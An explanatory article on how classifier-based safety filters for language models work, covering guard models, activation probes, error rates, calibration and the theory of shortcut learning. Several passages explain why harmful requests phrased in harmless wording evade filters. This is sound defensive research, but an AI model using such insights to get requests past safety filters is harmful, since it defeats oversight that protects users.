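# Decision boundaries and generalisation of text classifiers used as safety filters

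## How a text classifier works as a safety filter

A text safety filter is a program that checks what a person writes to a language model (the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini), or what the model writes back, and allows or blocks it. Most filters are classifiers. Developers collect many texts labelled harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. This procedure doesn't produce a written rule, so it takes some work to find out what rule the classifier follows.

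Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that refusal training, which teaches the language model itself to refuse, is not yet robust enough to replace a separate filter. Google DeepMind, where they work, now runs such filters in the public versions of Gemini.

Filtering is hard because harmful and harmless texts share so much vocabulary. Suppose a filter has to stop people from getting help with poisoning. A dog owner asks, "Which garden plants are poisonous to dogs?" Someone else asks, "How can I poison my neighbour's dog without anyone noticing?" The questions share many words, but only the second person wants help causing harm. A third person asks what to mix into the neighbour's dog's dinner so that it never wakes up, which is just as bad but contains no alarming words. Kramár and colleagues describe the same problem with hacking, where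 harmful requests look very much like the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like everyday programming.

### From text to decision

The filter first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then turns the tokens into a list of numbers, the vector x. In a real filter x has hundreds or thousands of entries, and few of them correspond to anything a person could name. For illustration, suppose it has two. The first, x₁, is 1 if the text contains an alarming word and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the text asks for help in doing harm. The filter multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant b:

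score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Training chooses w and b. Many filters then pass the score through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the texts:

σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The last step compares this number with a threshold τ. The filter blocks the text if the number is above τ and allows it otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs x for which the number equals τ, or equivalently w·x + b = ln(τ / (1 − τ)). For τ = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with a thousand it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line in higher dimensions. The boundary is flat in the space of x, but the network that produces x from the text is highly nonlinear, so it can be very irregular in terms of the actual wording.

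Two made-up filters both have b = −2.5. Filter A has weights of 2 for the alarming word and 3 for the harmful request. Filter B has weights of 3 for the alarming word and 2 for the harmful request.

| Text | Alarming word (x₁) | Harmful request (x₂) | Score, filter A | Score, filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often should I walk my dog? | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Which garden plants are poisonous to dogs? | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
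| How can I poison my neighbour's dog without anyone noticing? | 1 | 1 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| What can I mix into his dog's dinner so that it never wakes up? | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With the threshold at σ = 0.5, filter A classifies all four texts correctly, while filter B blocks the worried owner's text and lets the last request through. If the training data had contained only texts like the first and the third, there would be no reason in the labels to prefer A, because both filters give those texts identical scores.

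Most problems with safety filters come from the difference between stable features and shortcuts. The harmful request is a stable feature, because its relation to the label holds in new data. The alarming word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Texts like the second and fourth, which the shortcut alone would misclassify, form the leftover group. The number of these texts in the training set matters a great deal, as does the training procedure. Max-margin training, a much-studied kind, picks the boundary that leaves the closest examples as far away as possible. An example's margin is how far its score falls on the correct side of the boundary.

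Changing the threshold does not fix filter B. At τ = 0.9, the filters block a text only if its score exceeds about 2.2, and both block only the third text. At τ = 0.3, both block everything except the question about walks. No threshold makes filter B block the last text while allowing the owner's, because it scores the owner's text higher. Changing the threshold shifts the boundary but leaves its orientation the same, which only training can change.

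Shortcuts of this kind persist in current filters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) includes a test on harmless texts containing words typical of prompt injection, the practice of planting instructions in text that a language model will read. Three well-known filters, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, became more likely to block a text as the number of trigger words increased, while the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms. Testers also use XSTest, a hand-built set of 250 safe prompts full of suspicious vocabulary and 200 unsafe prompts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

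### Counting the errors

A filter's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it blocks, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it lets through. Recall, or detection rate, is 1 − FNR. Both error rates depend on the threshold. AUC is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. In the table, filter A has an AUC of 1. Filter B ranks three of the four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. On a test set made up only of texts like the first and third, both filters would have an AUC of 1.

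Harmful exchanges are rare, so even a filter with a low FPR can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. It blocks 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct. Perfect recall would raise that to only 9%, but cutting the FPR to 0.01% with recall still at 90% would raise it to 47%. This is why people who run filters care so much about the second or third decimal place of the FPR.

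Public tests rarely measure the FPR that precisely. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. The best on incoming prompts, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, detected 94.9% of the harmful ones at an FPR of 0.0%. But the test contained only 300 harmless prompts, and zero errors in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, by the usual 95% bound. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 wrong blocks in the example above. The test also deliberately excluded borderline texts, so we can learn little from it about cases like the dog owner's.

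Results are very different on a harder test set. Meta reports in the model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, another open filter, 69% recall at an 11% false positive rate (FPR) for English replies, and 43% recall at a 3% FPR across seven other languages. An error rate depends on both the filter and the texts used to test it, so quoting it without identifying the texts is close to meaningless.

A filter is calibrated if its scores match how often texts are harmful, so that nine in ten of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* shows that a filter can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard scored almost the same on F1 (84.91 and 84.83), a measure from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of blocks that are correct, but WildGuard did worse on the two measures that penalise misplaced confidence.

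Calibration also depends on how common harm is. If a filter is calibrated on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, a score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that an exchange is harmful. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000, so the same score means a chance of roughly one in 1,100.

Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use. In mild cases, only the proportions of different kinds of text change, but the texts themselves can change too. For example, a filter trained on short questions about pets may receive a forty-page veterinary report, or slang that did not exist when the training data was collected. An adversarial input, by contrast, is a text that someone chose or altered because the classifier gets it wrong. The difference matters for testing because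 ordinary users don't look for the classifier's errors, while someone who does can find errors too rare to show up in a random sample.

### Four kinds of filter

Filters differ mainly in which network produces x. The simplest modern kind is the fine-tuned encoder, a fairly small network that reads the whole text at once, condenses it into one vector and computes a linear score from it, as in the formula. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained one with 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 127,465 labelled conversations.

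A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. It writes its verdict as a word, but developers can also get a numerical score from it. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one such model, describes taking the probability that the first token is "unsafe" and applying a threshold to it. The model in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) answers a yes-or-no question about the text, and the software converts the raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1. With only two options, this number is the sigmoid of the difference between the raw scores. A language model's last layer normally computes each raw score as a weighted sum of its final vector, so the difference is also a weighted sum of that vector and has the form w·x + b.

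The third kind, a prompted language model, needs no safety training of its own. The operator gives a general-purpose model the text and an instruction to judge it. In the version that Kramár and colleagues used, the model returns a verdict directly, so there is no threshold to adjust. Running a second large model on every exchange can double the cost of the service.

An activation probe avoids most of that computation. It is a small classifier whose input x is the vectors of internal activations that the protected language model already computes while reading a prompt. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a prompted model, with comparable accuracy. They got an even lower error rate, though with wide error bars, by accepting the probe's decision when its score was extreme and passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a prompted model.

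Large models are more expensive to run, but they aren't clearly better at detecting obviously harmful text. Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the best guard models and the best prompted models on ordinary content moderation, and the guard models were about five times faster. In a more controlled comparison, Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter language model twice on the same data, once to write out its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, and the small encoder reached 82.90. Na suggests that either moderation does not need reasoning or the standard tests are too easy for reasoning to improve the scores. The second explanation seems quite likely, because some of these tests contain so few difficult cases.

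### What the filter reads

A filter may read the prompt, the reply, or the whole exchange. Reading the prompt lets the operator stop a harmful request before the language model processes it. Reading the reply gives the model a chance to respond safely first. If someone asks how to poison a dog and the model declines, there is nothing to block. Meta reports that in some of its internal tests, filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering replies did, and also increased refusals more. Artificial Analysis points out that an operator who filters replies may have to hold back the text until the check is done.

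Some harm is visible only in the reply, as when an innocent-looking question draws out a dangerous answer. Some replies are also hard to interpret without the prompt. For example, "About two spoonfuls, mixed into the food" could be a vet's advice about medicine or instructions for poisoning someone. A filter that reads both the prompt and the reply can distinguish the two. Na's encoder produces three verdicts for each exchange: whether the request was harmful, whether the model complied, and whether the reply was harmful.

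### From comment scores to guard models

Perspective API, the best-known predecessor of these filters, scored comments on news sites. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia, and that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It took a short text and returned a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, roughly the likelihood that the text was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. It had most of the problems described above. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. The scores assumed an even split of toxic and harmless comments, which no real forum has, and researchers chose thresholds separately for each study. Hartmann and colleagues also found that language model developers had come to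 rely on it to clean training data and grade model outputs. Jigsaw will shut the service down on December 31, 2026, and will offer no direct help to users who have to move, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Guard models replaced earlier classifiers when filters had to judge conversations with a machine. Meta released the first Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, in 2023 with 13,997 training examples, according to *TRACE* (2026). The survey in *Opir* (2026) finds that models derived from Llama Guard or modelled on it dominate the current generation. In September 2025 Alibaba's model team released Qwen3Guard, which was trained on 1.19 million examples (Qwen, 2025). Newer models also replace the fixed list of forbidden categories with a policy that the operator writes. Examples are the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) and Mistral's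 Shieldstral, released in August 2026. On Mistral's own text benchmarks, reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, Shieldstral and the smaller OpenAI model both have an F1 of 84.9, Qwen3Guard-8B has 84.0, and Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard in the *TRACE* list, has 69.1. Anyone can download these models, but some of the filters around the big commercial systems are not available for download, including the probes in Gemini and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules.

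## Theory: where a linear classifier puts its boundary when features are correlated

Filters A and B differed only in their weights. Training sets the weights, and for a linear classifier we can often calculate what they will be. If harmful and harmless training examples overlap, so that every boundary makes some mistakes, the best weights depend on averages and correlations over the whole training set. If some boundary separates the examples perfectly, the weights eventually depend only on the examples closest to the boundary.

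### When harmful and harmless texts overlap

Suppose a filter measures the number of alarming words in a text (x₁) and the text's length (x₂), both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. On average, harmful texts score 2 units higher than harmless ones on alarming words and 1 unit higher on length. Longer texts contain more words of every kind, including alarming ones, so the two features have correlation r within each class.

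Assume that each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The harmless texts have mean μ₀, the harmful ones have mean μ₁, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The density of class k at a point x is then proportional to

exp(−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ))

The best possible classifier compares the two densities. In the logarithm of their ratio, the terms that are quadratic in x are the same for both classes and cancel, which leaves

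ln [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

This is a linear score with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). How common harm is affects only the constant, so it shifts the boundary without turning it. If the two classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the boundary would be curved. With the numbers above, the formula gives

w = (2 − r, 1 − 2r) / (1 − r²)

| Correlation within each class | Weights (alarming words, length), up to scale | Lowest possible error rate, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts |
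|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 15.9% |
| 0.8 | (1.2, −0.6) | 13.2% |

Length has the same relation to harm in all three rows, but its weight goes from positive to zero to negative. At a correlation of 0.5, a text with 2 extra units of alarming words is expected to be 1 unit longer. Harmful texts are exactly that much longer, so their length adds no information. At 0.8, the expected difference is 1.6 units, but harmful texts are still only 1 unit longer. Among texts with the same number of alarming words, the harmful ones are therefore 0.6 units shorter on average. For example, a long news report of a poisoning trial and a short request for poison might contain equally many alarming words, and the report's extra length is then a reason to allow it.

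The negative weight on length reduces errors. At a correlation of 0.8, a classifier that kept the weights (2, 1) would have an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 15.9% if it ignored length.

A linear classifier can give a large weight to a feature that has no relation to the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple case. One feature is signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the noise alone, x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the right weights are (1, −1). Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model has to correct for age to identify a high reading.

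*Explainable AI needs formalization* also derives the weights for the Gaussian case. The suppressor's weight is −r·s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight, where r is the correlation between the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the informative feature and the suppressor. If the informative feature's standard deviation were five times the suppressor's and the correlation were 0.8, the suppressor's weight would be four times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same model to test methods for explaining classifiers. Someone who reads a filter's weights as a list of what it treats as dangerous will misinterpret the suppressors.

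The weights also stop being the best ones when the correlation changes, even if the average feature values of harmful and harmless texts stay the same. Suppose training at a correlation of 0.8 produced the weights (1.2, −0.6), and the filter is then used on a service where length and alarming words are uncorrelated. Its error rate there is 25.1%, compared with 13.2% for the best weights for that service.

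The reliance on alarming words described so far is not a fault in training. These words carry information that nothing else in the data provides, so a filter that ignored them would make more mistakes on similar texts. A classifier's use of a shortcut it doesn't need is harder to explain. In the four texts about dogs, the presence of a harmful request always determines the label, so a filter could ignore alarming words without making more mistakes.

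### When a boundary separates the training examples

Perfect separation is common because the vector x usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. If x has at least as many entries as there are training examples, some hyperplane almost always separates the examples, even with random labels. Usually many hyperplanes do, and the training procedure determines which one the classifier uses.

The label y is +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and an example's margin is m = y(w·x). Developers usually train classifiers by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a single example and never reaches zero. Once w separates the examples, doubling it doubles every margin and lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. The decisions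 at σ = 0.5 depend only on the direction of w, not its size.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction approaches the solution of this problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The max-margin solution is the shortest w for which the smallest margin is 1. An example's distance to the boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖, so this w puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. Training leads to this solution even though neither ‖w‖ nor the distance appears in the loss.

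An example's influence on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is its margin. An example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with a margin of 10. As the weights grow, these ratios become very large, and nearly all further change comes from the examples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors. In the limit, the weight vector w is a weighted sum of support vectors, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin solution.

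Training approaches that limit very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the classifier became more confident in the mistakes it still made. A safety filter trained for that long could likewise become more accurate but worse calibrated.

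### A worked example

Let x₁ stand for wording again, with the value +3 if the wording is alarming and −3 if it isn't. Let x₂ stand for intent, with the value +1 if the text asks for help in doing harm and −1 if it doesn't. Wording gets the larger numbers because a network may represent some features much more strongly than others. The classifier has no constant term b.

Suppose first that wording and intent agree in every training example. Harmful texts are then (3, 1) and harmless ones (−3, −1), and both impose the same condition, 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest w that satisfies it is (0.3, 0.1), so wording contributes 0.9 to the score of a harmful training text and intent only 0.1. Wording contributes more because max-margin training favours small weights, and a feature with large values can produce the same score with a smaller weight. As a result, the filter lets through a harmful request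 in harmless wording, (−3, 1), which scores −0.8, and blocks the dog owner's question, (3, −1), which scores +0.8.

Adding one harmful request in harmless wording to the training set adds the condition −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The two conditions sum to 2w₂ ≥ 2, so w₂ must be at least 1, and the shortest solution is w = (0, 1). A single counterexample therefore reduces the weight on wording to zero, however many ordinary examples there are.

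Real texts also contain many details that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose the counterexample mentions a certain town, and the network represents the town as a third feature, with the value 3 in this text and 0 in all the others. The second condition becomes −3w₁ + w₂ + 3w₃ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is w = (3/14, 5/14, 3/7). Its squared length is 0.36, compared with 1 for the solution that relies on intent alone. The classifier has memorised the exception, because the town adds 1.29 to the counterexample's score and lifts it from −0.29 to 1. The next harmful request in harmless wording doesn't mention the town, so it scores −0.29 and the filter misses it.

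| Training set | Weight on wording | Weight on intent | Weight on each detail | Score of a new harmful request in harmless wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and intent always agree | 0.30 | 0.10 | none | −0.80 |
| One counterexample, no detail | 0 | 1 | none | +1.00 |
| One counterexample with a detail | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Three counterexamples with different details | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.27 | +0.18 |

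More counterexamples help if their details differ. With two, the new request scores exactly 0, and with ten it scores +0.64. But a thousand copies of one counterexample give the same max-margin solution as a single copy, because they all impose the same condition. Similarly, if developers write a hundred hard negatives (harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones) from one template, the classifier may just learn the template.

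Training approaches all these solutions only in the limit, and real training stops earlier. In a set of 100,000 examples, one misclassified text can add as little as 0.000007 to the average loss. If training stops at an average loss of 0.001, the classifier may still misclassify a lone counterexample. In practice, then, the number of counterexamples matters, even if some are copies.

### The theorem on shortcuts

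Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved a general version of the same effect. They generate each example as follows:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The shortcut z equals y with probability ρ, and −y otherwise.
- The input is x = (B·z, y, δ), where B is the size of the shortcut and δ consists of d − 2 independent standard normal numbers.

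The second entry of x is the label itself, so it is a perfect stable feature. The noise δ corresponds to the town. The leftover group consists of the examples with z ≠ y.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier for n training examples, k of which are in the leftover group. It states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

- n > N₀,
- 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·ln(3n), and
- B > C₂·√(d/k),

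then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the score than the stable feature does, that is, B·w_z > w_y. Put less formally, the exceptions have to be rare, there has to be enough incidental detail to memorise them, and the shortcut has to be large.

The proof constructs a classifier that ignores the stable feature. It uses the shortcut for every example and corrects the margins of the leftover group by giving the noise features the weights γ·Σyᵢδᵢ, summed over that group. The dot product of a leftover example's noise with itself is about d. Its dot products with the noise of other examples average zero, and their sum over the group fluctuates only on the scale of √(kd). The noise weights therefore raise the margin of every leftover example by about γd and hardly affect the other examples. The shortcut alone would give the leftover examples a margin of −1, so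 raising it to the required +1 takes a γ of about 2/d. The squared length of w is then about 4k/d + 1/B². With k = 100 leftover examples, d = 10,000 features and B = 20, that is 0.04, compared with 1 for using the stable feature alone. The rest of the proof shows that any classifier relying more on the stable feature than on the shortcut has a longer w, even if it also uses noise.

The memorised noise doesn't recur in new texts. The margin of a new leftover example is centred on w_y − B·w_z, which is negative, so the classifier gets at most half of these examples right.

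Puli and colleagues also simulated a linear model with d = 300, B = 10 and 1,000 training examples. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training data but only 10% of the test data. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on the test data. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut was right and about 30% when the shortcut was wrong. A model that used only the second entry would have classified every example correctly.

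The simulation is stronger evidence than the theorem for filters of realistic size, because the values in the appendix put the proof's constant C₁ above five million. With 100 leftover examples out of 1,000, the theorem would require more than four billion features, and the simulation had 300. The simulation's leftover group was also at the theorem's limit of a tenth of the data. The conditions on n and B hold comfortably. The theorem establishes that max-margin training can prefer a shortcut to a perfect feature, and the simulation shows ordinary training doing so at a modest scale. Convergence is very slow, so the simulated model may still have been some way from the max-margin solution.

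Earlier theoretical work mostly studied shortcuts in models with more parameters than training examples, which can memorise almost anything. The simulated model had fewer parameters than examples and still failed. Puli and colleagues prove a corollary for this case too, but with their constants it applies to even one leftover example only when there are more than 100 million training examples.

Penalising large weights, the usual remedy for memorisation, did not help much. In a version with 800 features, the best penalty brought test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse. Puli and colleagues suggest this is because a tight limit on the weights favours the feature with the largest values, which here is the shortcut. Making the leftover examples count more in the loss doesn't change the max-margin solution. Dropping some of the other examples can change it, but leaves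 less data to learn from.

### Uniform margins

Max-margin training requires every margin to be at least 1 but allows some to be much larger. This lets a classifier use a shortcut such as wording, which gives large margins to texts whose wording matches their label and small margins to the exceptions. A classifier that relied on intent alone would give all texts the same margin.

Puli and colleagues therefore propose aiming for uniform margins. Their Theorem 2 applies to the same data with fewer features than examples (d < n). If a linear classifier gives every training example exactly the same margin b, then with probability 1 its weights are (0, b, 0, …, 0), so it uses only the stable feature. Any weight on the shortcut would raise the margins of one group and lower those of the other. The noise features would have to cancel that difference exactly in every example, and there are too few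 of them to do that.

Some loss functions encourage uniform margins. One adds a penalty of λ·score² to the cross-entropy, so increasing the margin beyond a certain point raises the loss. In the simulation, losses of this kind led to 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs. They also improved results on a dataset of real online comments.

The theorem's requirement that d < n is a serious restriction. The worked example with the town has three features and only two different conditions. Its solution (3/14, 5/14, 3/7) gives every training example a margin of exactly 1, yet the classifier has still memorised the exception. An activation probe with several thousand inputs would need more than that many varied examples before the theorem could apply.

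Whitening is a different way towards uniform margins. It means transforming the features before training until they are uncorrelated and the data varies equally in every direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that ordinary max-margin training minimises

Σ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the data along direction k and vₖ is the weight on that direction after whitening. A direction with a variance of 9 is therefore nine times cheaper to use than one with a variance of 1. Whitening sets all the variances to 1 and removes the discount. It also makes the squared length of the weights equal, almost exactly, to the average squared margin, so every margin above 1 adds to the cost.

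When features outnumber examples, the solution on whitened data in their synthetic model is proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. This is the Gaussian formula, except that the covariance is computed over the whole training set rather than within each class. When the noise in both the stable feature and the shortcut has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, their limit formula gives a contribution of 0.97 from the stable feature and 0.02 from the shortcut, however large the shortcut is.

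### Which assumptions hold for moderation data

The argument holds only if the shortcut is larger than the stable feature. In the worked example without counterexamples, if wording has size B and intent has size 1, a harmful request in harmless wording scores (1 − B²)/(1 + B²). This is −0.8 for B = 3, 0 for B = 1 and +0.6 for B = ½, so when wording is the smaller feature, the filter catches the request despite having seen none like it in training. Size also affects which feature a network learns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model in which the shortcut's margin initially grows faster only if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the stable feature's strength. If α is the share of examples in which shortcut and label agree, the shortcut must be more than 1.25 times as strong when that share is 90%.

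There is little evidence that shortcuts in text are large in this sense. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on bird photographs in which the background predicts the species type, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, where a classifier judges how two sentences relate and negation words serve as the shortcut, whitening made no significant difference. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and that the task may need them. Alarming words could be different, since they are closely related to a text's topic. Developers could check this on their own filters by comparing how much x changes when only the wording changes with how much it changes when only the intent changes.

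The assumption of linearity is less of a problem. An activation probe fits the theory directly because it computes a linear score on fixed activations. Fine-tuned encoders and guard models fit it less well, because training changes the features along with the weights. Still, *Position* (2026) cites a 2020 extension of the max-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The paper reports that margins kept growing in image classifiers, as predicted. A two-layer network that Puli and colleagues trained on their synthetic data also stayed below 40% accuracy on the test set.

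A classifier may rely more on a shortcut when the stable feature is non-linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data whose true label depends on whether two inputs differ. No straight boundary can express this rule, but the shortcut is linear. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the shortcut eventually suppresses the stable feature.

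It is also uncertain whether most networks tend towards the max-margin solution, because they are trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam did not reach that solution in a simulation by Soudry and colleagues, but Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that it has a similar tendency.

Of the theory's assumptions, real moderation labels most clearly violate the one that a perfect stable feature exists. "How much of this medicine would be dangerous?" could come from a worried parent or from someone planning a poisoning, and the text doesn't show which. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect stable feature may not exist in CivilComments, a standard collection of online comments marked as toxic or not, because some of its labels are ambiguous.

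When no feature predicts the label perfectly, the shortcut can become useful again. Suppose a filter's estimate of intent matches the label in 95% of texts and the wording matches it in 90%, with independent errors and equally many harmful and harmless texts. The best classifier adds the log-odds, which are ln 19 ≈ 2.9 for intent and ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for wording. A text with harmful intent and harmless wording then has a 68% chance of carrying a harmful label, so a filter with its threshold at 0.7 would let it through. The shortcut also contributes in the whitened model of Holstege and colleagues. If the noise in both features rises from 0.1 to 1, the stable feature contributes 0.40 and the shortcut 0.24, even though whitening has removed the shortcut's advantage in size.

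The uniform-margin theorem no longer applies either. When there are fewer features than examples, a single mislabelled text in Puli and colleagues' data prevents any linear classifier from giving every example the same positive margin. Losses based on uniform margins can still help, but without the theorem's guarantee.

Puli and colleagues mention a weaker condition under which the best classifier would not use the shortcut. The labels may be uncertain, as long as the shortcut doesn't help predict them once the stable feature is known. Moderation labels could easily violate this condition too. If annotators mark some harmless questions as harmful because the words alarm them, the wording predicts the label even among texts with the same intent. A filter that ignored the wording would then do worse on held-out texts labelled by the same annotators, and a developer using that test to choose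 between filters would pick the one that uses the shortcut.

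## Theory: which of several predictive features a neural network learns

In a linear classifier, the size of a feature strongly affects how much weight it gets. A neural network with hidden layers can also build new features out of its inputs, and some are much harder to build than others. For example, a network can detect an alarming word from a single token, but to detect intent it must combine several words. In many experiments, networks learn only the feature that is easiest to build, which researchers call simplicity bias.

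### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made artificial data in which they knew how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of cuts that gives the best possible accuracy. Every example had 50 features, and any one of them was enough to predict the label perfectly. The first feature was linear, with values between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. The other 49 were "5-slab" features, in which the two classes alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts.

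To find out which features a trained network used, researchers replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature's usual range of values but removes its relation to the label. If accuracy drops to 50%, the network depended on that feature, and if the scores stay the same, the network ignored it.

Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, whereas randomising all 49 complex features at once changed neither their accuracy nor the distribution of their scores. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples with the linear feature removed.

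Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images made by joining a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Relying on the simple feature does not reduce accuracy as long as that feature is perfect. In another version of the data, the linear feature was right for only 95% of examples, while each of the complex features (now with seven bands) was right for all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, which suggests that they had memorised most of the leftover group, as the linear classifiers did in Puli and colleagues' simulation.

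A network of this kind is also just as confident when the complex features contradict the simple one. A safety filter with the same fault would confidently give a low score to a harmful request in harmless wording. Passing only the uncertain cases to a larger model, as Kramár and colleagues do, would not catch that request.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the features are independent of one another within each class, that exactly one feature separates the classes with a single cut, and that the others could also classify every example perfectly, but only with a non-linear boundary. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the trained network is equivalent to one with two hidden units. One unit responds to high values of the linear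 feature and the other to low values, and neither depends on any other feature.

This network is a max-margin classifier in the theorem's sense, which is that it achieves the largest margin for a given size of its parameters. In a network with hidden layers, this margin is different from the distance to the boundary, and Shah and colleagues point out that a boundary based on all the features would lie much further from the examples. Building a slab feature takes extra hidden units, so parameters of the same size produce a larger margin when the network uses them for the linear feature.

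The theorem's conditions also favour the linear feature by giving it a wider gap between the classes. The two classes must be at least 2 units apart in the linear feature, but they come within 1 unit of each other in every other feature. Shah and colleagues' proof, for a narrower kind of data, holds even when the linear feature has a much smaller gap than the others, so gap size is probably not the whole explanation. The theorem also assumes that features are independent within each class, which is a strong assumption for text because features such as length and alarming words are correlated.

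Some networks still learn complex features. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired digits with photographs so that the digit only narrowed down the answer. The digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, while trucks and dogs appeared with a different digit. The correct label was always the object in the photograph. When Du then tested all combinations, the network classified dogs paired with the digit 1 as cats 99% of the time. It had used the photograph to tell animals from vehicles and the digit to choose which animal.

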